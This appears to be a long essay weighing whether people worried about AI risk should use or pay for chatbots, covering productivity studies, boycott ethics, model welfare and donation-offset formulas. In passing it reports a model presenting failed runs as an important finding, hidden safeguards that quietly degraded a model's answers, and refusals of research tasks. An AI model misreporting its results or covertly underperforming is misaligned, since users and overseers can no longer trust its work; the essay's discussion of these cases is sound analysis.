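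The models are best at work where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

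*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is more directly relevant to safety researchers who run experiments. It tests whether a model can decide which experiments to run, separately from whether it can write the code. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, programmed and ran it. The first model then read the results and chose the next experiment. It had 40 hours on a single H100, a specialised AI chip, for each of eight research tasks. The tasks ranged from choosing training data to making models resist prompts designed to misuse them. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

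Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed a little over 17 hours on the chip to match what the human expert achieved in 40. That made it about 2.3 times as efficient, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as one with a human. A small safety group with few chips and little money for salaries would save both chip time and money.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, checkable results, which favors the models in the comparison. The trend also depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

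*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried handing their own jobs to AI models. They marked the models against the standard Epoch expects of employees. In October the two best averaged 65%, and every one of their attempts would have been sent back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models, an error that a safety researcher who trusted the result would have published.

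A newer round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), found rapid improvement, but none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch has handed part of one job, making basic charts, over to AI because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time.

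Delegating a task to an agent can save time on average even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher checks every attempt and does the whole task by hand when the agent fails, she spends just under two hours on average. That saves about an hour even if every failed attempt is worthless, provided the check catches the failures. Astra's misread experiment shows how a check could miss a failure.

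Researchers who need reliability get much less from the models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied too much on tests with neat answers. Extrapolating from METR's chart suggests that the best models of September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam found that OpenAI's own estimate for real research work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter.

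Models are weakest at deciding what is worth doing, which matters a lot in AI safety because nobody can look up whether a research direction will reduce the risk. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged confidently. Other researchers agreed with those judgements about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so most models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing.

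METR found the same weakness in its own field. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the best recent attempts "borderline above the bar", while the best attempts a year earlier were clearly below it.

Policy researchers should expect something similar. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

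The productivity argument is therefore strong for a researcher who already knows which experiment to run and would otherwise spend a week programming it. It is weaker for someone whose main job is choosing a research agenda or judging grant applications. That person may still save time on reading and drafting, but has to do the hardest part of the work themselves.

### If only the worried abstain

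*How can I use AI without increasing AI risk?* expresses a fear of falling behind. It also warns that if only worried people held back, the result would be a "personal responsibility vortex" that shifted power away from safety.

For one person deciding whether to subscribe, this adds little to the first argument. Suppose AI doubles the output of each of 1,000 safety researchers. If one of them abstains, the field loses 0.05% of what it would have produced. The productivity argument already counts that loss, which won't noticeably shift the balance of power. Anyone who dismisses one subscription's effect on OpenAI as negligible can't consistently claim that one abstainer has a significant effect on the balance of power.

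The productivity argument is more serious as advice to the whole community. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

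If the claimed doubling is accurate, and safety research and work on making AI more capable each start at 100 units a year, capabilities work rises to 200. If the safety community doesn't use AI, it stays at 100, half the capabilities total. If it uses AI and gains just as much, the two remain equal. If it gains only half as much, it reaches 150, three-quarters of the capabilities total.

There are reasons to expect something like the last case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that there is little data on whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams. They suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate because progress is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its bad behaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving. The poor results on safety proposals fit this. Using AI would still leave safety research better off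 than abstaining would (150 units against 100), but it wouldn't restore the old balance.

Keeping the balance between safety and capabilities research would not be enough if both sped up. Chan and colleagues note that governments and other institutions may not speed up along with AI research. If the pace of both kinds of research doubled, regulators would have half as long to understand each new model, however productive safety researchers were.

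A subscription doesn't buy the tools that lab employees use, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can, and have stronger models that they haven't released. Wildeford's number is loose, but if it is roughly right, worried people can't catch up with the labs by paying $20 a month. In that case, the productivity argument is stronger when it compares them with other outsiders, such as companies that lobby against AI regulation.

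Labs can also limit what they sell. In November a software developer complained that Claude models sabotaged AI research at every stage. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company weakens answers when customers ask about AI research, but said that during training it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that this left Fable 5.2 about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas.

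This may even suit safety researchers. Faster kernels mostly help people train bigger models, so a limit on them could slow capabilities work more than safety work, at least outside the labs. But the two kinds of research share a lot of skills. For example, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks.

Hidden limits would be worse than refusals, because someone measuring what a model can do, or using one to analyse an experiment, needs to know whether its performance has been deliberately reduced. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with safeguards meant to make the model less effective at certain work without telling the user. A safety researcher would have been paying for wrong answers that looked like ordinary mistakes. Pearl reports that AI researchers were furious and that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

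One person who replied to the question about AI use expected to need a paid service eventually to compete with everyone else, but planned to wait until OpenAI's fourth generation of products, counting GPT-4 as the first. They reasoned that by then they would have withheld three-quarters of the money and encouragement they might have given OpenAI on its way to success, while still getting nearly all the productivity.

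The plan looks quite good for the first couple of years. A $240 subscription was a much larger share of OpenAI's revenue in 2023 than it is today, and the trial with 16 programmers suggests that experienced people lost little by going without the models in early 2025. The plan looks worse now. Going by the numbers in the models' names, GPT-6.2 Astra belongs to the third generation, so this person would still be waiting while researchers around them handed whole experiments to agents.

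### From monthly plans to daily bills

Some of the people who are most worried about AI now use it all the time. In early November Mowshowitz wrote that if AI took over its own development as quickly as METR's report suggested it might, everyone would probably die. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* on which Claude model to use for everyday jobs and which to save for the hardest ones. Mowshowitz doesn't treat the danger as a reason to avoid using the models.

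LessWrong users also mention their use of AI in passing now. In November 2026, dprkay worried in *dprkay's Shortform* that a METR graph about Anthropic's progress pushed readers toward one conclusion, and so had Opus 5.5 redraw it in several ways through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The graph was evidence that Claude was speeding up AI development, but dprkay mentioned using Claude in only half a sentence. In 2023 a similar user might have opened a thread to ask whether paying for the model was defensible.

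AI bills can be much larger than they used to be. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A chat uses a few thousand tokens, but an agent that works all day, rereading files and results, might read 50 million and write 2 million. That would cost $480 before any discount for rereading, as much as two years of a standard subscription. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices.

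The table below compares these amounts, assuming a researcher who works 250 days a year and costs $150,000 a year to employ. The last column reuses the earlier invented figures for how much extinction risk OpenAI's revenue adds and how much safety researchers remove.

| Use of AI by one researcher | Cost per year | Productivity gain that covers the cost | Productivity gain that outweighs the added risk |
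|---|---|---|---|
| Standard plan | $240 | 0.16% | 0.0005% |
| $200-a-month plan | $2,400 | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| $480 a day through the API | $120,000 | 80% | 0.24% |
| $2,400 a day, as at OpenAI | $600,000 | 400% | 1.2% |

On these figures, a heavy user needs a much larger productivity gain to justify the price than to offset the added risk. This would reverse only if the researcher did less than 1/300 of the good the example assumes. Many people doubt that safety research does nearly as much good as the example assumes, so this is less reassuring than it sounds.

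Large bills also compete with salaries for funding, unlike a $20 monthly subscription. A safety organisation could nearly hire another researcher for $120,000, and that money wouldn't go to a frontier lab. Kwa's "no-brainer" referred to a small expense with a modest gain. An organisation spending this much has to compare the model with a researcher it could hire, and the models' poor judgement about research directions matters more.

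There seems to be no public total for what safety organisations pay the labs, but individual studies give some idea of their needs. Jaffe and Sherburn's study, for example, was too large for two people with $20 subscriptions. They tested 20 models, mostly with six attempts at each of eight tasks, which makes about 950 runs. At up to 40 hours each, the runs could have needed nearly 38,000 hours on H100 chips, in addition to the cost of the models and the experts.

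Labs sometimes supply researchers with money or models. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Labs have given METR free model access and credits. Baig did the work on research proposals with a co-author from Anthropic, in a fellowship programme the company runs. Researchers in this position aren't paying a frontier lab, so the worry about funding one doesn't apply to them.

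Free access has a different drawback, because the lab can set conditions. Anthropic gave METR an unusually close look at its research and kept the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had removed evidence, which is better than publishing nothing. But the public can't see most of what persuaded the evaluators. A group that buys its own access through an API has less to lose by publishing something the company dislikes.

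It is unclear how much the community as a whole has changed, because nobody seems to have surveyed its members about which models they use or pay for. METR's survey of 349 technical workers covered a different group. The evidence of change comes from forum posts, the methods of published studies and the developers who wouldn't join METR's trial, all of which overrepresent people who use AI a lot. People who stopped using chatbots, for example, have little reason to keep posting about it. Published studies can't show what share of advocates, grantmakers or volunteers pay for AI models, or whether people have accounts because the productivity argument persuaded them or because their employer provided them.

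Some users may be hiding their use of AI as well. The person who planned to wait for OpenAI's fourth generation also planned to tell almost nobody about any AI they did use, to avoid adding to its reputation for being useful. They would tell only people worried enough about extinction to vote quickly for shutting down the whole field.

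## Refusing on principle or to set an example

Alexei, the LessWrong user who avoids chatbots altogether, responded to the argument that one more subscriber makes little difference by saying that individual consumers have no other leverage. But Alexei also called the refusal a life choice, and people don't usually drop a life choice when they learn it doesn't affect the market. Other abstainers also have reasons that don't depend on the money. Some don't want to be complicit in work they think could end in disaster, some expect others to take their warnings more seriously if they abstain, and a few worry that the models themselves might be people.

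### The restaurant analogy

Alexei was answering someone who asked how to feel morally about chatbots. The asker accepted that their own use was negligible, but felt a strong disdain for chatbots, which seemed to them like the beginning of the end. They compared the situation to that of a person whose family was killed by someone who got away with it and now runs the best restaurant in town. One more dinner there would do no harm, but the bereaved person probably still wouldn't eat there.

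Thomas Kwa thought the analogy failed because OpenAI had developed ChatGPT recklessly, not out of malice. Kwa added that with open models there wasn't even greed. The reply was that most people would still avoid the restaurant if its owner had killed their family through recklessness. That seems right. Courts punish a drunk driver who kills someone less severely than a murderer, but nobody expects the victim's relatives to become the driver's customers.

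A bigger problem with the analogy is that the killing has already happened. The diner stays away out of loyalty to the dead, whereas the people a misaligned AI might kill are still alive, and the subscriber wants to protect them. A closer match would be a restaurant owner who spends the profits on explosives and stores them under the street. Most people would refuse to eat there too, but largely because their money would buy explosives, which again raises the question of how much $20 matters.

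A restaurant is also easy to replace. If the killer were the only doctor in town, the bereaved person might well make an appointment, and a researcher whose experiments depend on a frontier model is closer to that situation.

Alexei's own argument, which didn't rely on the restaurant, was that most people would agree this technology could turn out very badly, and that basic morality therefore forbids taking part. Alexei compared taking part to destroying a commons, a shared resource such as a fishery, with no easy way to make amends. No single boat empties a fishery, so protecting one usually requires a rule that covers even catches too small to matter on their own.

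### Is there a rule against supporting AI companies?

Philosophers use the word "deontological" for rules that hold even when breaking them would do some good. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether such a rule forbids supporting AI companies. He starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin may be wrong about what the killing would achieve. Far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are, so everyone is safer if even the few who are right hold back.

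People who pay a lab because they have calculated that their work does more good than the payment does harm may be fooling themselves, since they choose the numbers and want the subscription. A firm rule against paying would protect them from this, but it would also stop those who had calculated correctly.

Alexander has trouble saying which rules are absolute. A rule that people should act only as they would want everyone to act would require Ukraine to disband its army, since a world without armies would have no wars. A weaker version forbids being the first to break a norm that generally works. It would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let Alexander mislead readers for a good cause, because plenty of other bloggers already spread mild misinformation. Alexander settles on a rule against doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, except where the norm has broken down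 and following it would let an enemy take advantage.

On this basis Alexander thinks people who support the more responsible labs probably aren't breaking an absolute rule. AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so any norm against supporting them is "pretty thoroughly broken". No other group seems to be avoiding the least responsible labs on the understanding that everyone else will too. Alexander admits that this reasoning would also excuse someone who became a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others.

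The conclusion is weaker for subscribers than for people who work with the labs. Alexander's misinformation example shows that other people breaking a norm justifies joining them only if keeping to it means losing to them. A safety researcher deciding whether to join a lab can at least argue that a worse lab might otherwise win the race, but someone who cancels a $20 plan only loses some productivity. Alexander thinks a blogger who gets 10% fewer subscriptions because rivals are less honest has lost too little to justify misleading people. A worried person who gets 3% less work done without a paid chatbot loses even less.

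A subscriber could still deny that paying would be bad if everyone did it, by describing the act narrowly as paying for a tool to use in safety research. If everyone followed that rule, only safety researchers would pay, and their payments would make little difference to the labs. But if the act is described as buying a standard plan, and all eight billion people did it, the labs would take in $1.9 trillion a year, almost 40 times OpenAI's current revenue. Anyone who fears faster AI development would call that bad. Alexander's rule gives no way to choose between the two descriptions.

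In *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, the EA Forum user TFD argues that supporting a lab is wrong in principle only if the supporter believes the lab is likely to cause great harm. Nobody would object to supporting a company that used AI to help puppies. If only the lab's actual danger counted, the supposed rule would really be a judgement about consequences. TFD advises critics who think someone is wrong about a lab to say so, instead of accusing them of breaking a moral rule.

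This fits adekcz's view that most ChatGPT subscribers aren't to blame, because they don't expect a catastrophe. It also means that only the people most worried about AI have a duty not to buy it, just as only a buyer who knows a bicycle is stolen has a duty not to buy it. A harder problem is that TFD doesn't say how likely the harm must seem. According to the *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, safety researchers' estimates of the probability of a very bad outcome range from 2% to 97%. A rule that binds the researcher who estimates 97% may not bind the one who estimates 2%. It also wouldn't bind someone who pays Anthropic in the sincere belief that the company makes a catastrophe less likely.

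### How far the comparison with vegetarians goes

*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, published when ChatGPT Plus was new, begins with an objection vegans often hear, that the animal is dead anyway. It answers a smarter version, that vegans are too few to affect the market, by arguing that small numbers can grow. In Germany, the number of vegans doubled between 2016 and 2020, and the market for plant-based products almost doubled between 2018 and 2020.

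The writer suggested that people who couldn't manage without LLMs could still use them less, as flexitarians eat less meat without giving it up, and adopt each tool as late as possible. They could also avoid advertising the technology, for example by not posting AI art to 10,000 followers. The writer thought the timing was good because the norms for using LLMs at work hadn't settled. For example, someone applying for a PhD that year would still be competing with some people who hadn't used a chatbot to improve their research proposals.

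One reader pointed out that vegans usually claim to give up nothing, since vegan food can be tasty, healthy and affordable, and that very few well-paid jobs are harder to get as a vegan. But if cooking meat were among the best-paid and most respected jobs, the reader argued, a vegan might help animals more by eating enough meat to stay good at the job and spending the income and free time on changing the system. Another reader guessed that at most 1–10% of people would stick to a boycott, and that those who did would be in a much worse position to work on AI safety. A third predicted that boycotters would become "irrelevant Luddites" and then die out, comparing them to people who left social media for good reasons and took those reasons with them.

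These replies overestimated what abstainers were giving up at the time. When METR tested experienced programmers two years later, AI still slowed them down. The replies are more convincing today, at least for people who run experiments. The comparison with social media is weaker, because people who cancel ChatGPT can still post on LessWrong, so they don't lose their audience as they would by leaving a social network.

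One vegetarian didn't accept the comparison at all. This was the person who told nem that $60 a quarter might very slightly raise the risk of extinction. They refuse meat on principle and tend to disregard arguments about impact, because they think it is important that some people refuse, whether or not decades of abstinence have changed the supply chain. They were less concerned with principle when it came to AI, since "a moral stance means nothing in a world where we lose". They called reducing existential risk a cold calculation. (Their calculation still gave them a reason not to pay.)

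The distinction makes some sense. A vegetarian who fails to change the meat industry has still avoided eating animals, and others may carry on the cause, but nobody can do that if humanity dies out. Still, few people would excuse a passenger for robbing the others because the ship might sink, so principles don't necessarily stop mattering when the stakes are this high.

The EA Forum commenter whose team relied on ChatGPT distinguished the two cases differently, saying that killing or eating a sentient being may be wrong in itself, whatever the effect on demand, while paying OpenAI matters only through its effect on the risk from AI. If so, a subscriber who reduces that risk by more than the subscription adds has no reason to feel guilty. Alexei, who objected to taking part at all, would presumably disagree.

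### Whether refusing makes warnings more believable

Ladish thought vegetarianism was probably not the most effective choice on a simple count of consequences, but that it could help people coordinate. Vegetarians show others that they care by publicly giving something up. An EA Forum post from early 2023 applied this reasoning to ChatGPT Plus. It listed three points for a boycott and three against, without taking a side.

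One argument for refusing was that it might make it easier to warn people about AI. If a friend asked whether the writer had signed up for the new ChatGPT, the writer could say that it looked amazing but that they had decided not to, then explain the danger when the friend asked why. The writer also noted that animal rights activists are usually vegan or vegetarian and that some climate activists don't fly.

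Vegetarians can set an example more easily because they eat with other people, who notice what is on the plate, whereas nobody notices a missing subscription. In early 2023 a friend might well have asked about ChatGPT because it was news. An advocate who gives up chatbots completely might now lose two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year. If ten good conversations result, each has taken ten hours, and inviting people to dinner would take less time. An advocate who cancels only the paid plan loses much less time and can still tell people about it.

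Refusing to pay may not impress anyone, though, because most people who use chatbots have never paid for one. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity when insincere people wouldn't make it. Going without AI entirely is harder and therefore more convincing, but it carries a risk for people who speak about AI in public. An advocate who hasn't tried a recent model may describe it wrongly and lose more credibility than the sacrifice gained.

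Climate advocates who fly have a similar problem. Flying doesn't make their claims about warming wrong, but listeners who can't check the science may look at how the advocates behave. Most people can't check arguments about superintelligence either, so they may reasonably wonder why someone who expects OpenAI to kill everyone pays it $20 a month. The 2023 post offered no evidence on how often listeners think this way.

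The post's main argument against a boycott was that only systemic change really matters. A boycott, or even talking about one's own refusal, might distract from alignment research and from lobbying governments. An advocate who flies to a conference to argue for a tax on flights isn't contradicting herself, because she wants a rule that applies to everyone, including her. Another EA Forum commenter thought it was a time for "empathic communication with the public" instead of a boycott, and mentioned a New York Times reader whose comment about extinction risk had resonated with other readers.

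A commenter named Sanjay thought the case for a boycott would be stronger if AI safety had a coherent activist movement that recruited people and lobbied decision-makers. PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May 2023. It has since built the kind of movement Sanjay described, but its advice on how to help doesn't include giving up chatbots. PauseAI suggests writing letters, posting flyers, joining protests, donating and joining a local group.

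PauseAI wants to stop the development of more powerful general systems, but its proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal. When asked whether GPT-4 would kill everyone, it answered that current models were not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably wouldn't be either. A member who uses ChatGPT is therefore not doing anything PauseAI wants to ban. Paying for ChatGPT is more awkward, because the money helps OpenAI develop the more powerful systems PauseAI wants to stop.

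An EA Forum user who agreed with PauseAI's ethos considered using only older versions of ChatGPT, to avoid creating demand for new ones. This might slightly affect what OpenAI learns about its customers, but a subscriber who uses only an old model pays the same $20, which the company can spend on the next model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, don't seem to have told readers to stop using or paying for chatbots either. Like PauseAI, they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

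PauseAI does value visible sacrifice. It says protesters show that they are willing to spend time and energy to make people listen. This is close to the hoped-for effect of a boycott in the 2023 post, though a protest outside OpenAI's office is much easier to notice than a cancelled subscription.

### The models' own interests

In April 2024 the LessWrong user JenniferRM objected for a reason unrelated to extinction. She argued that if a model is something like a person and has to work without pay, this is probably slavery, and slavery is wrong. The subscription fee goes to the company, so paying it resembles paying a slave owner.

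JenniferRM drew on Immanuel Kant's principle that one should always treat people as ends, never merely as means. As evidence that the models might be people, she cited their success on psychological tests such as the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. She gave little weight to models' denials that they are people, because she was almost certain that companies train them to deny it. That is a fair reason to distrust the denials. But models also learn from text in which humans describe their own experiences, so a model's claim to be a person isn't strong evidence either.

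The post was very unpopular, mostly because of its form. It consisted largely of an unedited conversation with an AI model, which one reader thought would take close to an hour to get through. Months later, a comment criticising it had 94 upvotes and was the most popular on LessWrong at the time. JenniferRM complained that almost nobody had addressed the argument itself. One critic did explain the lack of alarm, writing that most people don't believe language models are sapient and so see no slaves to free, and that there is no need to suppose these people are callous.

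Another user took the argument seriously and asked whether it applied equally to Claude. They were certain, for several independent reasons, that paying OpenAI was wrong for them, but they were unsure about Claude and discussed the question with it. They came away with some rules for treating Claude as more than a tool. They would explain what their requests were for, answer its questions and look things up for it. Before running an experiment on Claude, they would ask another instance of it for consent.

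Claude gave payment little importance in its replies. One reply likened refusing to pay to using slave labour without paying the slave owner. That is a good point if the models really are slaves, because someone on the free tier benefits from the same work. JenniferRM nevertheless would not use a model for her own benefit if money was involved, but she might pay if the model badly needed something from her, as a visitor might bribe a guard to get food to a prisoner.

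The conversation is weak evidence about what Claude wants. The user who shared it admitted that Claude was responding to their framing, and predicted that Claude would agree more with JenniferRM if she asked. JenniferRM thought Claude seemed "a decent bloke" and found its stated preferences helpful. She remembered having to press earlier OpenAI models to accept basic moral premises. But the difference in manner may only reflect how the two companies train their models, and a model that is pleasant to talk to isn't necessarily better off.

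Another LessWrong user worried more about getting used to ignoring signs that a model might be a person than about wronging one once. Midway through a long stretch of medical research that Claude was doing for the user's sick friend, the user asked what it would like in return. Claude's answer was to talk about something more interesting once the emergency was over, and they did. Making a habit of this takes little effort and doesn't require deciding whether Claude is conscious.

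In August 2025 Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end abusive conversations. The company intended this for rare, extreme cases and expected most users never to notice it. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

JenniferRM objected to models doing unpaid work, even for polite customers, so letting a model leave an abusive conversation doesn't answer the objection. Cancelling a subscription wouldn't free a model either. At most, the company would run it a little less, and nobody knows whether a model that had preferences would want that.

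## Donating to cancel out a subscription

Jeffrey Ladish, like Nem, planned to match a chatbot subscription with a donation, and made the fullest case for doing so in a March 2023 EA Forum post. Ladish expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT Plus over two years, and decided to give $240 to MIRI and $240 to GovAI, an institute that researches AI policy.

Ladish had no strong view on offsets in general, but thought they were much better than doing nothing, which is what people who contribute to a shared problem usually do. Offsetting also makes people notice what they are contributing to, and Ladish thought a lot of harm comes from losing track of this. Ladish also saw offsets as a way to coordinate, since a public donation, like going vegetarian, shows others that a person cares. Ladish promised not to think less of anyone who paid without donating, but would notice if other people made similar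 commitments.

Peter Hartree replied that $480 is less than an hour's work for someone whose time is worth $500 an hour, and wasn't sure so small an amount deserved such careful thought. Hartree also doubted that such a donation would send a good signal, since Hartree's first thought on hearing of one would be that the donor had "taken their eye off the ball". David Reinstein answered that Ladish was thinking the question through for other people's benefit too, and one reader who had been wondering whether it was ethical to subscribe found the post useful. Dickens later adopted the same ratio, but little of the wider coordination Ladish hoped for seems to have happened.

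### How much to give

When Daniel Eth asked why the offset should be one to one, Ladish admitted to having no principled reason. The ratio was just a decent Schelling point, an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Ladish doubted that estimating the harm would help much, but invited arguments that it would.

Others suggested donating much less. In June 2024 a commenter on *Boycott OpenAI* claimed that giving less than $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants mostly for work on AI risk, would offset giving OpenAI $20. The commenter said they would happily press a button that did both, and that they held the claim strongly but weren't justifying it in the comment. In a later EA Forum thread, someone thought $10 a year to the LTFF would more than offset a subscription costing $240 a year. When asked why 1 to 24 was the right ratio, they said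 they hadn't really thought about it and didn't intend to.

Dickens built a model to estimate the donation needed to cancel out a subscription. It starts with the extra capital that a subscription helps a lab raise through a higher valuation. It divides that amount by the $66 billion that Dickens expected frontier AI companies to spend in 2026, which gives the subscriber's share of the harm. It then multiplies that share by the cost of cancelling all the harm. Dickens guessed that this cost would be 10 to 100 times what the AI safety community was spending, which he put at $30 million to $100 million a year, so the total would be $300 million to $10 billion.

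The model's average estimate of the donation needed to offset a dollar of subscription spending was 87 cents, but the median was only 6 cents, or about $14 a year on a standard plan. A few extreme cases produce most of the average. For the average to reach 87 cents when the median is 6, the upper half of the model's cases must average at least $1.68. That is more than the $1.09 implied by three pessimistic assumptions: a dollar of revenue adds $36 to a lab's valuation (Anthropic's multiple in September 2025), the lab raises 20% of that increase, and offsetting the harm costs the full $10 billion.

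Dickens said the cost of cancelling the harm was the hardest number to estimate, and conceded that money alone can't make AI safe. Safety funders now expect to give well over $1 billion in 2026, which is within the range estimated to cancel all of the labs' harm. Yet few people in the community would say that harm may already be fully offset.

### Working out the ratio from total spending

The person who suggested $10 a year did describe how to be more precise. Treat the subscription as if the lab had found a $20 bill on the ground, and assume that a small percentage rise in safety spending cancels an equal percentage rise in capabilities spending. Write *s* for the subscription, *d* for the donation, *S* for the world's yearly safety spending and *K* for its capabilities spending. The subscription raises capabilities spending by the fraction *s*/*K*, and the donation raises safety spending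 by *d*/*S*. They cancel when the two fractions are equal, so

*d* = *s* × *S*/*K*.

A one-to-one offset is therefore right only if the world spends as much on safety as on capabilities. Giving $10 for $240 assumes that it spends 24 times as much on capabilities. The formula doesn't need an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone, because a higher risk makes the payment more harmful and the donation more valuable. (It does assume that safety spending works. Somebody who thinks only a worldwide ban would help should count only the money spent on getting one.)

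For *S*, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders expect to give this year. The total is about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), some of which may go to work on other catastrophic risks. The total counts some money twice, because funders also give through one another, and leaves out what the labs themselves spend on safety.

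*K* is harder to estimate. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and many AI chips are used for work unrelated to frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so half the spending figure may be closer to *K*.

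A much narrower total counts only computing at the two companies that sell most of the subscriptions in this debate. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of it in 2026, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the two companies will spend roughly $80 billion. (Kahn's figures for Anthropic's first half are about $3 billion higher, which hardly changes the result.)

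| What counts as capabilities spending | 2026 total | Donation for $20 | Donation for $240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending by the four technology companies | $730 billion | 5 cents | $0.61 |
| Half of that | $365 billion | 10 cents | $1.22 |
| Computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $80 billion | 46 cents | $5.55 |

These numbers support both of the low guesses. Even with the narrowest total, the offset is under $1 for each $20 spent, and $10 a year is more than enough. Donating at Ladish's ratio would give about 43 times the amount needed.

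A cautious subscriber might adjust the result upwards. The comparison to a found $20 bill leaves out the money that a subscription helps a lab raise from investors. For Anthropic this year, that was about equal to the subscription money itself. Counting it brings the offset to $11 a year. If the labs spend another $1.85 billion on safety themselves, *S* doubles and the offset rises to $22, which is still less than two months' subscription.

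Oddly, the formula makes the offset more expensive as other people give more. The funders in Manifund's table gave about $570 million in 2025. With that figure and the same $80 billion, $1.70 would have been enough. An extra dollar is a smaller percentage of a bigger budget, so it counts for less under the assumption of equal percentages. This is reasonable if funders pay for the best projects first, but it means that people who use the formula give less when safety work is more neglected.

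### If safety work is short of people

In Ladish's thread, a commenter called TheoC objected that a one-to-one ratio of donations to subscription spending was far too low. TheoC understood AI alignment to be short of ideas, talent and infrastructure much more than money, so giving a lab more resources would speed up AI much more than extra money for alignment would speed up solutions.

Ladish had heard something similar about one of the two recipients, MIRI, whose staff had said it wasn't heavily funding-constrained, though they believed they could use more money. Ladish suspected the same was true of GovAI but hadn't asked. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI replied that it was funding-constrained. It expected a lack of money to prevent hires and improvements to its programmes over the next couple of years, and it hadn't yet secured enough to stay at its current size for that long, though Garfinkel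 thought it probably would soon. People who run nonprofits have an obvious reason to say they need money, but Garfinkel was specific and offered to share details of the budget, whereas TheoC was describing an impression of the whole field. Both could be right, since GovAI could lack the money to hire good researchers it has found even if such researchers are scarce across the field.

The formula can allow for a shortage of people. Let *m* be the amount of useful work that an extra dollar buys, compared with an average dollar already being spent. The donation becomes

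*d* = *s* × *S*/(*m* × *K*).

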